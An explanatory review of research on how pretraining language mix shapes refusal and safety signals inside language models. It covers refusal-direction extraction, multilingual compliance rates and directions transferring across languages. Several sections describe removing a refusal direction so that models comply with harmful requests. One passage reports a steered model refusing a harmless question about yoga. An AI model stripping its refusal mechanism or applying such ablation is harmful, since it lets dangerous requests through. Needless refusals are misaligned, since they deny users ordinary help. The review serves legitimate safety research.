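# How the language mix of pretraining affects where refusal and safety behaviour sit inside language models

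## Training corpora, languages and the internal signals behind refusal

Developers pretrain a large language model by having it predict the next piece of text across a corpus of trillions of words, in which English usually far outweighs every other language. They then train the model to act as an assistant, which includes teaching it to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or terrorism. These refusals are much more reliable in some languages than in others. Researchers can now locate signals inside a model that drive refusal. Does the language mix, meaning each language's share of the pretraining corpus, determine whether those signals work in all languages or only some?

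To study how the language mix of pretraining affects where refusal sits inside a model, researchers need access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The evidence therefore comes from models with published weights, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Chinese families Qwen, Yi and Baichuan.

### Two stages of training

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides model development into pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and post-training, where it learns to follow instructions and match human preferences. Some developers also use continued pretraining, in which they pretrain a finished model further on new text, often to add a language.

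Language models predict text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A tokenizer splits the text using a vocabulary that the developers fix beforehand. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) lists vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for Llama 2 and 125,696 for the model it introduces. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of XLM-R, an older multilingual model, uses an average of 2.4 tokens for a Chinese word and 1.4 for an English word. The same request can therefore occupy more positions in one language than in another, which makes it harder to compare what happens inside the model at "the same" position.

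Safety training uses far less data than pretraining. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its earlier models for safety. Annotators first wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe behaviour, along with safe answers for the model to imitate. After a few thousand of these, annotators instead compared several answers to a prompt and picked the safest. A second model learned to predict their choices, and Meta used its scores to train the chat model further. In an experiment on how much safety data was needed, the full safety set had about 100,000 samples, compared with 900,000 for helpfulness. *Yi* (2024) reports that the Chinese company 01.AI tuned its chat models on fewer than 10,000 dialogues in total, with safety as one of many topics.

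English is also the main language in the second stage, at least at Meta. Red-teamers testing Llama 2 used prompts in other languages too, but they looked for unsafe output in English. An English-shaped refusal mechanism in such a model could come from the corpus or from the safety work, and the finished weights don't record which.

The content of a corpus can also differ between languages. 01.AI's ordinary rules could not catch all the pornography and gambling content in the Chinese pages it collected, so it trained extra filters to remove it. Meta chose not to scrub toxic text from the Llama 2 corpus. The training data of two models may therefore have the same percentage of Chinese text but quite different amounts of harmful Chinese text.

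### How much of each language

Few developers publish the language mix of their pretraining data. Meta did for Llama 2, in a table of 27 languages, but for Llama 3 it gives only a total of 8% for "multilingual" tokens. Google describes the corpus in *Gemma 2* (2024) as "primarily-English data" and gives no figure. 01.AI mentions 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and Yang and colleagues sort Baichuan 2's 2.6 trillion tokens by type of source, not by language.

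Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the undisclosed language mix of pretraining corpora from the models' output. They had each pretrained model generate 100,000 sequences from only the beginning-of-text token, ran a language identifier on the output, and used each language's share as an estimate of its share in the corpus.

| Model | English | Chinese | Where the figure comes from |
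|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.70% | 0.13% | Disclosed; a further 8.38% is unidentified, partly program code |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | Estimate by Takase and Honda; Meta discloses 8% multilingual tokens |
| Gemma 2 | no figure | no figure | Google: "primarily-English" |
| Yi | no figure | no figure | 01.AI: both languages, without a split in the text |
| Qwen2.5 | 77.7% | 16.2% | Estimate by Takase and Honda |
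| Qwen3 | 73.4% | 22.8% | Estimate by Takase and Honda |
| Baichuan 2 | no figure | about 55% | Figure used by Guo and colleagues |
| Common Crawl (web archive) | 43.0% | 4.1% | Sample by Takase and Honda |

For Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages matched the disclosed one well, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 13-billion one (1 would be a perfect match). Because the coefficient compares only orderings, this is good evidence that Chinese comes second in Qwen2.5 but much weaker evidence that its share is 16% and not 25%. The Llama 3.1 estimate has some independent support, since it leaves 7.7% for languages other than English, close to Meta's figure of 8%. The Baichuan 2 figure is less certain. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the Baichuan 2 report, but that report's description of the pretraining data contains no language shares.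 They reran their analysis at 40% and 70% to see whether the exact value mattered. The estimate for Gemma 3 (74.9% English) can't be used for Gemma 2, because Google increased the amount of multilingual text between the two, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

Qwen comes from a Chinese company, but the table's estimates suggest that its training mix is mostly English with a large Chinese minority. Of the models listed, only Baichuan 2 could be called Chinese-dominant. Models with similar English shares can also be trained on very different amounts of Chinese text. English makes up about nine-tenths of the corpus for both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, but the corpus grew from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion. Multiplying each corpus size by its Chinese share gives roughly 2 billion tokens of Chinese text for Llama 2 and about 400 billion for Llama 3.1. If Llama 3.1 handles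 Chinese safety differently from Llama 2, the dominance of English is a poor explanation, because it barely changed.

Continued pretraining changes the language mix again. Swallow, a Japanese adaptation of Llama 3.1, added 210 billion Japanese tokens to the 274 billion that Takase and Honda estimate were in the original model's training data.

When a training corpus is secret, researchers often use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on, as a stand-in for its share of the corpus. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classes a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource if it makes up between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. Polish and Japanese are high-resource by this measure, Hindi and Korean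 are medium-resource, and Yoruba and Swahili are low-resource. There is some basis for using Common Crawl this way, as *MEXA* (2024), a paper on evaluating English-centric models in other languages, notes that the language mix of training data differs from that of the web but correlates with it.

However, a language's share of Common Crawl can differ greatly from its share of a model's training corpus. Russian makes up 9.8% of the Common Crawl sample but 0.13% of Llama 2's corpus. Under the same cut-offs, Llama 2's own figures would leave English as the only high-resource language and move Polish, at 0.09%, to the lowest group. Common Crawl shares are also the same for every model. They can be used to rank languages within one model, but Chinese gets 4.1% for both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so they can't be used to measure the differences between models that a study of language mix needs.

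### The refusal direction

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The smaller Yi model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

*vector after the layer = vector before + attention output + feed-forward output*

In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step works on one token at a time. Each layer takes its input from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output back, so a signal added by one layer is available to all later layers. Researchers call the stream's value at a particular layer and token an activation.

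To find the signal for refusal, researchers collect harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations at one layer *l* and one token position *i*, average each group and subtract:

*r(l, i) = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts*

The vector *r* is a candidate refusal direction. It counts as a refusal direction if adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones.

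In a toy example with two numbers per activation, two harmful English prompts have activations (5, 3) and (7, 5), with mean (6, 4), and two harmless ones have (1, 0) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 1). The difference between the means is (4, 3), which has length √(16 + 9) = 5. Adding it to the harmless activation (1, 0) gives (5, 3), the activation of the first harmful prompt. A second language with a harmful mean of (4, 9) and a harmless mean of (1, 5) has a difference of (3, 4), also of length 5. The two languages' activations lie in different regions, but subtracting the means removes whatever all prompts in a language have in common.

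Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by the product of their lengths:

*(4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96*

That is an angle of about 16 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. Suppose a third language has means of (2.8, 8.6) and (2, 8). Its difference is (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine of exactly 1 with the English direction but a length of only 1, a fifth of the English length. Cosine does not measure length, so high cosines between languages do not show that a model separates harmful from harmless requests equally well in all of them.

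The toy misleads in one respect. In two dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 between unrelated vectors would surprise nobody. In 4,096 dimensions, random directions almost always have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, and 0.3 is a strong sign of something shared. (Real activations fill their space unevenly, so the honest baseline is the same calculation with the harmful and harmless labels shuffled.)

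The method became standard with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a candidate direction at every layer and every token position between the end of the request and the start of the answer. They kept the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal and the least effect on everything else. Removing that direction reduced refusals of harmful requests in every model. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous. The direction was also present in the two families that had a good deal of Chinese in their pretraining, but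 the prompts were in English, so the experiments did not show whether the same result would hold for Chinese prompts.

Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. The literature review in *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, describes research by Wollschläger and colleagues that found cones containing infinitely many directions, each of which could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals made because the model can't do the task or the request is unclear. Still, steering along any of the 11 directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

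If many directions can control refusal, the directions computed from English and from Thai might be far apart and still belong to one shared mechanism. A wide angle between them is therefore only weak evidence of separate mechanisms. A stronger test is to check whether the direction from one language changes refusal in the other.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The subtraction above sorts prompts by whether they are harmful. A well-behaved model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the rest, so the resulting direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

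*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At the first position, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still lay near other harmful requests. At the second, they grouped by whether the model refused, so the same request lay among those the model answers. The choice of positions came from an earlier observation, described in a post on the paper, that deleting the formatting tokens after the request sharply lowers the rate of refusal.

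Zhao and colleagues note that the model may answer some harmful requests because, by the second position, it has misclassified them as harmless. Grouping alone can't rule this out, so they appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm and telling the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A harmful request therefore called for a word that normally begins a compliant answer. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction flipped the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". Either push could make the model refuse a harmless request when the question was absent, but only the first changed how it classified the request. This is hard to explain if the two directions represent the same signal.

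The separation between the two signals varies with depth. *HARC* (2026), a paper on safety training that ties them together, reports that their directions nearly coincide in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 and are furthest apart in the late ones. The general structure recurs across five model families. A study that takes its direction from a middle layer may therefore be measuring a blend of both signals.

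In other languages, a failure to refuse therefore has at least two possible causes. The model may not detect that the request is harmful, or it may detect the harm without producing the refusal signal. The names researchers use do not always show which signal they have measured. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, use the harmful-minus-harmless subtraction but first discard harmful prompts that the model leans towards answering, and call the result a refusal direction. Aziz and colleagues use the same subtraction and call the result a harmfulness direction. The distinction hardly matters in English, because the model refuses nearly everything in the harmful group. In a language where it answers most harmful requests, an unfiltered subtraction will capture little of the refusal signal.

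### Three possible arrangements

Wang and colleagues consider three hypotheses about refusal across languages. The first is that the refusal direction from English also works in other languages. The second, stronger hypothesis is that the direction from any language they call "safety-aligned", meaning one in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests, works in all other languages. The third is that refusal is specific to each language. These hypotheses correspond to English-anchored, language-general and language-bound arrangements of safety inside a model.

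Researchers draw evidence from the angles between directions, from safety neurons and from probes. Safety neurons are individual units whose removal weakens refusal far more than removing random ones does. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations in one language and test in another. A probe is usually scored by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

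| | Language-general | English-anchored | Language-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between directions | Small for every pair of languages | Small between English and each other language, wider between two others | Close to a right angle |
| Safety neurons | Mostly the same units everywhere | Other languages rely on part of the English set | Overlap no better than chance |
| Probe transfer | Good from any language to any other | Best from English outwards | Near 0.5 outside the probe's own language |
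| Effect of a new language mix | Little, as long as each language has enough text | The anchor weakens or moves to another language | Each language's safety depends on its own data |

A direction taken from English should work in German or Chinese whether the model is language-general or English-anchored, so testing that transfer cannot distinguish the two. Comparing the directions of non-English languages with each other can. Suppose that in an English-anchored model, each language's direction is the English one plus a deviation unrelated to those of other languages. The cosine between two non-English directions should then be roughly the product of their cosines with English. For example, if German and Thai each have a cosine of 0.8 with English, their cosine with each other should be only about 0.64. In a language-general model, pairs that include English should not be especially similar.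 However, English can still appear central if the model represents English prompts more cleanly, because the English average is then less noisy and has higher cosines with every other language's direction.

Raw neuron overlap can understate how much two sets share. Two random sets that each hold 1% of a model's neurons will share about 1% of their members, so an overlap of 20% is about 20 times the chance level. Probe results can instead make a model look safer than it is, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every harmful prompt in some language scores 3 and every harmless one scores 1, the AUROC is perfect, but a refusal mechanism that triggers at 5, a level suited to English, would miss every harmful prompt.

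These arrangements could also coexist. A model could represent harmfulness the same way across languages while the step from harmfulness to refusal depends on English, and the arrangement could differ between the middle and late layers.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to language mix, but the English-anchored case has two possible explanations. The anchor could be the language that dominates pretraining or the language of the safety examples. If the first explanation is right, a Chinese-dominant model should have a Chinese anchor, and a balanced model should have a weak anchor or none. If the second is right, a Chinese-dominant model with English safety training should still refuse by way of English. Both explanations make the same predictions for a model like Llama 2, because English dominates both its pretraining data and its safety examples.

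## How the training mix changes a model's internal representations

The language mix of pretraining can probably affect where refusal sits only if it changes a model's internal representations. Several groups have tested whether the mix changes these representations, without studying safety. Some compared released models, and others trained small models from scratch to control the mix.

### Decoding intermediate layers into words

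A language model picks its next token by comparing the last vector of the residual stream with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's score, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities:

*probability of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens*

The vectors have the same number of entries in every layer, so researchers can also run this calculation on an earlier layer's vector. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

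Suppose the stored vector for "flower" is (3, 1, 0) and the one for the Chinese word for it, 花, is (1, 3, 0). A middle-layer vector of (2, 1, 10) gives scores of 7 and 5, so "flower" gets 88% of the probability that the two words share. A later vector of (1, 2, 0) gives 5 and 7, so 花 gets 88%. The 10 in the middle-layer vector affects neither score because both words have a 0 in that position, and the logit lens misses anything that a model stores in this way.

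Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2 on three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. In the repetition task, the model had to repeat a Chinese word after seeing four examples. In the cloze task, it had to supply a missing word, such as "ball" in a sentence about something used to play soccer and basketball. They chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English equivalents so they could compare the probabilities of the two at each layer.

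In the largest Llama 2 model, which has 80 layers, the probabilities in the translation task were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary up to layer 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese word, although neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers.

The vectors in Llama 2's middle layers pointed mostly in directions that barely affect word scores, like the third entry in the toy example. Wendler and colleagues therefore suggest that these layers work with concepts rather than translating everything into English first, and that the concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because so much of the training data was English. They did not vary the amount of English, so they proposed repeating the experiment on versions of Llama 2 with a different language mix.

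### Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers each. The first was Llama 2. The second was an early Swallow model, which its developers made by continuing Llama 2's pretraining on mostly Japanese text. The third, LLM-jp, was pretrained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

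| Model | English | Japanese | Other | Training tokens | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.70% | 0.10% | 10.20% | about 2 trillion | 32,000 |
| Swallow (continued pretraining only) | 10% | 90% | 0% | 100 billion | 43,176 |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | 0% | 300 billion | 96,867 |

They used the same three tasks with 166 words, each in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so they picked words that the two languages write differently. Many words took up several tokens, and for these they multiplied the probabilities of the successive tokens.

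When the answer was in Japanese, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured the English word, as they had for Chinese. Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to both the English and Japanese words. In LLM-jp's middle layers, the Japanese word dominated, and English was almost absent in the repetition and cloze tasks.

French and Chinese answers are a harder test, because neither language had a large share in any of the three corpora. Llama 2 again went by way of English. Swallow's middle layers showed both English and Japanese, with English ahead. LLM-jp favoured Japanese when the answer was in Chinese and English when it was in French. A balanced mix of two languages therefore did not leave the model without an intermediate language. It had two, and the one that appeared was the one closer to the language of the answer. (Swallow broke this pattern when translating between French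 and Chinese, where Japanese was more prominent on the way to French. Zhong and colleagues suspect stray French–Chinese word pairs in its training data but could not check.)

Swallow is the most informative of the three because it started from Llama 2's weights. Across both rounds of pretraining, its data was about 86% English and 4% Japanese. Yet Japanese appeared in its middle layers, where it had been negligible in Llama 2. A language evidently does not need to make up most of a model's training text to appear there. About 90 billion tokens of Japanese were enough in Swallow, perhaps because they came last.

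The intermediate language may also affect the content of the answer. When Llama 2 was asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan, its leading answer in the middle layers was "nine", for September, when American schools start. The right answer, April, appeared only in later layers. The wrong month appeared in a single layer in Swallow and did not appear at all in LLM-jp. This is only one question, and the logit lens shows only the leading candidates.

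The main weakness of the comparison is that the models use different tokenizers. Llama 2's tokenizer has no single token for many Japanese characters, so it splits them into several. A word's score is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which lowers the scores of words split this way. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token word scores 0.5 and a three-token word scores 0.125. Swallow and LLM-jp have larger vocabularies. Wendler and colleagues had already noticed that the detour through English was weaker where a language had its own tokens. So part of the difference between Llama 2 and the two Japanese models may come from the vocabulary, which developers usually change along with the language mix.

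Zhong and colleagues took 30 pairs of English and Japanese words and averaged the change in Swallow's vectors between layer 26, where English was strongest, and layer 40. When they added this average change to the vectors at layer 26, the leading words switched from English to Japanese. The change was concentrated in a small number of the vector's 5,120 entries. If language is a component that can be added separately from meaning, it would largely cancel out when researchers find a refusal direction by subtracting the vectors for harmless prompts from those for harmful prompts in the same language. A model's middle layers could then switch from English to Japanese without changing its refusal direction.

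### Newer models and task performance

Developers have since replaced all three models, and results on their successors are less clear-cut. *Getting More from Less* (2024) reports no English in the intermediate layers of Qwen1.5. But *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025), which extended the Japanese work to Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and LLM-jp-3, found English almost everywhere in Qwen2.5. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because they used different versions of Qwen and different ways of deciding which language a layer was in. Still, they show that a label like "not English-centric" is a poor guide to what the logit lens will reveal.

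In the follow-up, the researchers tested whether a steady intermediate language helps a model answer correctly. They gave small models, with 1 to 1.8 billion parameters, short translation and geography questions in English, Japanese or Chinese. To disturb the intermediate language, they put long passages about Japanese, Chinese or American culture before the question, filling 20% to 100% of each model's context window. They then scored how consistently the later half of the layers kept to one language.

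On the geography questions, Qwen2.5's intermediate language was English in 33 of 35 conditions, whatever the language of the question or passage. LLM-jp-3's intermediate language varied between Japanese and English. Gemma 3's was English for English questions but often Chinese for Japanese and Chinese questions.

The consistency of a model's intermediate language predicted its accuracy poorly. LLM-jp-3 mostly did better when its intermediate language was more consistent, with a correlation as strong as −0.97 (lower scores mean more consistency). For Gemma 3, the correlation on English questions was positive, up to 0.98, but its consistency score hardly moved, so the coefficient means little. Gemma 3's accuracy on English questions after English passages fell from 29% to 12% as the passages grew longer, while its intermediate language stayed English and its consistency score stayed at 0.02.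 A model can get much worse at a task with no visible change in its intermediate language, which is a reason not to infer anything about refusal from the logit lens alone.

Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, used a logit lens to compare Qwen3 with a newer Swallow model built on it. Qwen3 shifted towards English in earlier layers than Swallow did. The method could only separate English from non-English tokens, because many characters could be either Japanese or Chinese. Jinnai calls the analysis suggestive rather than causal.

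Jinnai also tried to train both models to write their reasoning in Japanese, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded Japanese. Within a few hundred steps, the Swallow-based model always did so. After 15,000 steps, only 6 of 192 reasoning texts from the original Qwen3 contained any Japanese. Similar later training therefore had very different results depending on whether the model had undergone continued pretraining in Japanese.

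Safety training is also a later stage of training, so this result matters for refusal, at least as an analogy. However, the comparison is not clean, because the Swallow version had also received further instruction training from its developers. Qwen3 also had some ability to reason in Japanese at the outset, since between 33% and 43% of its reasoning texts on Japanese-language tests contained some Japanese, although a single character was enough to count.

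### Training small models on chosen mixes

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the language mix. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained five of their own, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. Four were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. The fifth was trained without English. All five used the same tokenizer, built from equal amounts of text in each language.

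They then trained a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (equally active in all of them). In every mix, scores were higher in the middle layers than in the early and late ones, so the languages shared features more in the middle. This was true whether or not one language dominated the mix, and also for the model trained without English, whose scores peaked in layers 5 and 6.

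This is evidence against the idea that models share representations across languages only because English links them. But the mix did make some difference. Harrasse and colleagues report that as the share of English rose from 20% to 90%, the overlap between the features of other languages and those of English rose from 77% to 84%. At 20% English, the other languages overlapped more with one another (89%) than with English, and that gap had nearly closed at 90% English.

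These percentages need caution because they do not fit the paper's own definition, which assigns a feature to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Each sequence is in one language, so two languages could share a feature only if exactly half of those sequences were in each. That rule cannot produce overlaps of 77% or more, so the researchers must have counted in some other way. The middle-layer result does not depend on these figures.

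### Forty matched models

In the largest controlled experiment, *Double Trouble* (August 2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained 40 models to test whether learning a second language changes how a model represents *English* concepts. All the models had 310 million parameters and 12 layers, with the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. They included models trained on English alone and models trained on English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

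A bilingual model sees less English than an English-only model trained for the same length of time, and it has to train for longer to see as much. No single comparison can remove both differences, so the researchers matched total training in one comparison and the amount of English in another. They ran each comparison twice, once with both models reading the same English documents and once with no documents in common. The bilingual model always trained for 1,500 steps in English and 1,500 in the other language, where 1,500 steps is about 49 million tokens. The English-only model trained for 3,000 steps to match the total, or 1,500 to match the amount of English.

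Separately trained models also use different coordinates, so the first entry of a vector in one model has no particular relation to the first entry in another. The researchers therefore fitted a separate rotation at each layer to match one model's vectors to the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. Rotation leaves all distances and angles within a model unchanged.

The test used 1,000 other English concepts, none of them among the 3,000 words, and 50 contrasts such as red and white, rice and bread, or individualism and collectivism. For each contrast, they drew a line from one end to the other and measured where each concept fell along it:

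*D = average over concepts of |position in model A − position in model B|*

If "wedding dress" sits at 5.0 between red and white in one model and at 7.6 in the other, it adds 2.6 to the sum being averaged. Some disagreement would arise even without a second language, because training starts from random numbers. The researchers measured this by comparing English-only models that differed only in their random seed, and subtracted the average:

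*excess = D(English-only, bilingual) − average D(English-only, English-only with another seed)*

An excess of zero means that the second language made no more difference than a new random start.

| What the two models had in common | Median excess | Average difference between seeds | Excess as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 0.16 | 2.26 | 7% |
| Amount of English, separate documents | 0.18 | 2.26 | 8% |
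| Total training, same documents | 0.53 | 3.20 | 17% |
| Total training, separate documents | 0.32 | 3.20 | 10% |

The excess was above zero for all eight languages in all four comparisons, but chance alone produces differences many times larger than what the second language adds. The seed comparisons varied with a standard deviation of 0.18 at 1,500 steps, so the first two medians are at most about one standard deviation above the average.

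The agreement across 32 comparisons is the best evidence that the effect is real, but the comparisons are not independent. They share a small number of English-only models, and an unusual English-only model would raise the results for every language compared with it. The seed average comes from only three pairs of models at each length, and each bilingual condition had a single training run.

In the top two rows, the bilingual model had trained for twice as long as the baseline models, so longer training could also explain some of the 0.16 and 0.18 excesses. Doubling the training of English-only models raised the difference between seeds from 2.26 to 3.20, a much larger increase than either excess. In the bottom two rows, training length was matched, but the bilingual model had seen half as much English as the baseline models. An excess remains in both comparisons, so neither longer training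 nor less English accounts for all of it.

The excess was small at the input, largest in the middle layers and smaller again towards the end. The peak remained when Mukherjee and colleagues scaled all vectors to the same length. The average excess was 0.386 in the layers and 0.014 in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They emphasise this gap, but differences between seeds are also far smaller in the embeddings. The gap is much smaller when the excess is measured as a share of those differences, at about 14% in the layers and 11% in the embeddings.

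The contrasts were about culture and values, so the researchers added 100 everyday physical terms, such as body parts, as a control. The average excess for these terms was 0.483, higher than the 0.386 for the main concepts, which suggests that the second language shifted English concepts in general rather than only bringing in its speakers' cultural associations. Harmful and harmless topics might shift as well, but nobody has measured whether such a shift would bring the two closer together or move both the same way.

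### Llama 2 and Baichuan 2

Guo and colleagues compared the released 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which is English-dominant, and Baichuan 2, which they estimate is Chinese-dominant. Both models have 32 layers and the same basic architecture, so the comparison comes close to a matched design at a realistic size.

They measured how well each model's activations predict activity in human brains. They used existing scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*, 49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. They predicted the signal at each point in the brain's language areas from a model's activations on the same text, and correlated the prediction with the real signal. They divided this correlation by the highest one that the noise in the scans would allow, so the best possible score is 1.

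| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan 2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| BLOOM (multilingual) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The first two models each scored highest in their dominant language, and their top scores were the same. Baichuan 2's lowest score was for French, although the paper's abstract describes it as worst with English.

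Each language's scans came from a different institution, which could make one set easier to predict than another. This can't explain the reversal, because the two models scored 0.50 and 0.85 on the same Chinese scans. The tokenizers are a more serious concern. Llama 2 splits a Chinese word into 3.8 tokens on average and Baichuan 2 into 1.6, so Llama 2 may represent Chinese worse partly because its tokenizer breaks words into smaller pieces. The two corpora also differ in content and quality, and the 55% Chinese share is uncertain.

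A language may not need to dominate the corpus to shape a model's representations. Guo and colleagues class Qwen2.5 as multilingual, not Chinese-dominant, yet it predicted the Chinese scans almost as well as Baichuan 2 did. The example of Japanese in Swallow also suggests this.

### What is missing for refusal

None of these experiments measured refusal. The logit lens shows which word is gaining probability, the 40 models show where concepts lie relative to one another, and the brain scans show how much a model's activations have in common with a listener's brain activity. A refusal direction could shift or stay the same whether or not any of these changed.

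The researchers only pretrained the models in the best-controlled experiments, so those models had no refusal behaviour to measure. The models are also very small. The smallest Llama 2 model has more than 20 times as many parameters as the bilingual models and saw roughly 20,000 times as much text. Size can change the pattern. When Harrasse and colleagues trained models with only 4 layers, shared features no longer peaked in the middle layers. A comparable experiment on refusal would need models large enough to refuse reliably, pretrained on different language mixes and then given identical safety training.

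## One refusal direction across fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues measured refusal itself, in released chat models with billions of parameters. They reported at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025 that a refusal direction found in one language also controls refusal in others, provided the model refuses reliably in the language the direction came from. They could not vary the language mix of these models, so any conclusion about pretraining has to come from comparing languages and models that also differ in other ways.

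### The prompts and the judge

Their dataset, PolyRefuse, starts from English prompts that Arditi and colleagues used. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, three collections of dangerous or abusive requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate them all into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. For each language, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute candidate directions, a further 32 to choose among the candidates, and 572 harmful prompts for testing.

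WildGuard, an open-source model, labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The researchers first machine-translated non-English answers into English. The compliance rate is the share of the 572 harmful prompts that a model complied with.

An answer can count as compliance without being harmful. One of the printed examples is a request for a social media campaign that mocks overweight people. After the researchers removed the refusal direction from Gemma 2, its Korean answer was a campaign that encouraged people to accept their bodies. Wang and colleagues note this case and report that such answers are a fairly small share of the total. The Japanese answer has the same flaw, proposing a campaign called "Love Your Shape". The compliance rates are therefore best read as a measure of whether the model refused, which is what matters for a refusal direction, rather than how dangerous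 its answers were.

### Compliance rates before any intervention

| Model | English | German | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 9.6% | 13.5% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

These five languages rank in the same order in all three models, and the Chinese rate is between the German and Korean rates in each. Gemma 2 refused most reliably. Although its corpus was mostly English, its compliance rate in Korean was lower than Qwen2.5's in English.

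The amount of text in a language does not by itself explain the pattern. Llama 3.1 complied with 25.0% of the Japanese prompts but 10.0% of the Thai ones. Japanese is high-resource by its share of Common Crawl, whereas Wang and colleagues list Thai among their middle- and low-resource languages. Something else must be lowering the Thai rate or raising the Japanese one, and safety training and translation quality are obvious candidates.

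Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to "safety-aligned" languages but give no fixed cut-off for the term. They highlight compliance rates above 10%. If that were the cut-off, Qwen2.5 would fail in ten of the 14 languages, including German and Thai, which they later use as examples of safety-aligned languages. In practice, they class only Yoruba as misaligned. The study therefore compares 13 languages in which the models refuse most harmful requests with one in which they answer most of them.

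### Moving a direction from one language to another

In the first transfer test, Wang and colleagues took a refusal direction from English and tested it on prompts in all 14 languages, using models of several sizes from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi families. In the second, they took directions from German, Chinese and Thai, which differ in language family and script, and tested them in the three models listed above. Removing the direction mostly ended refusal in every safety-aligned language, whichever of the four source languages it came from.

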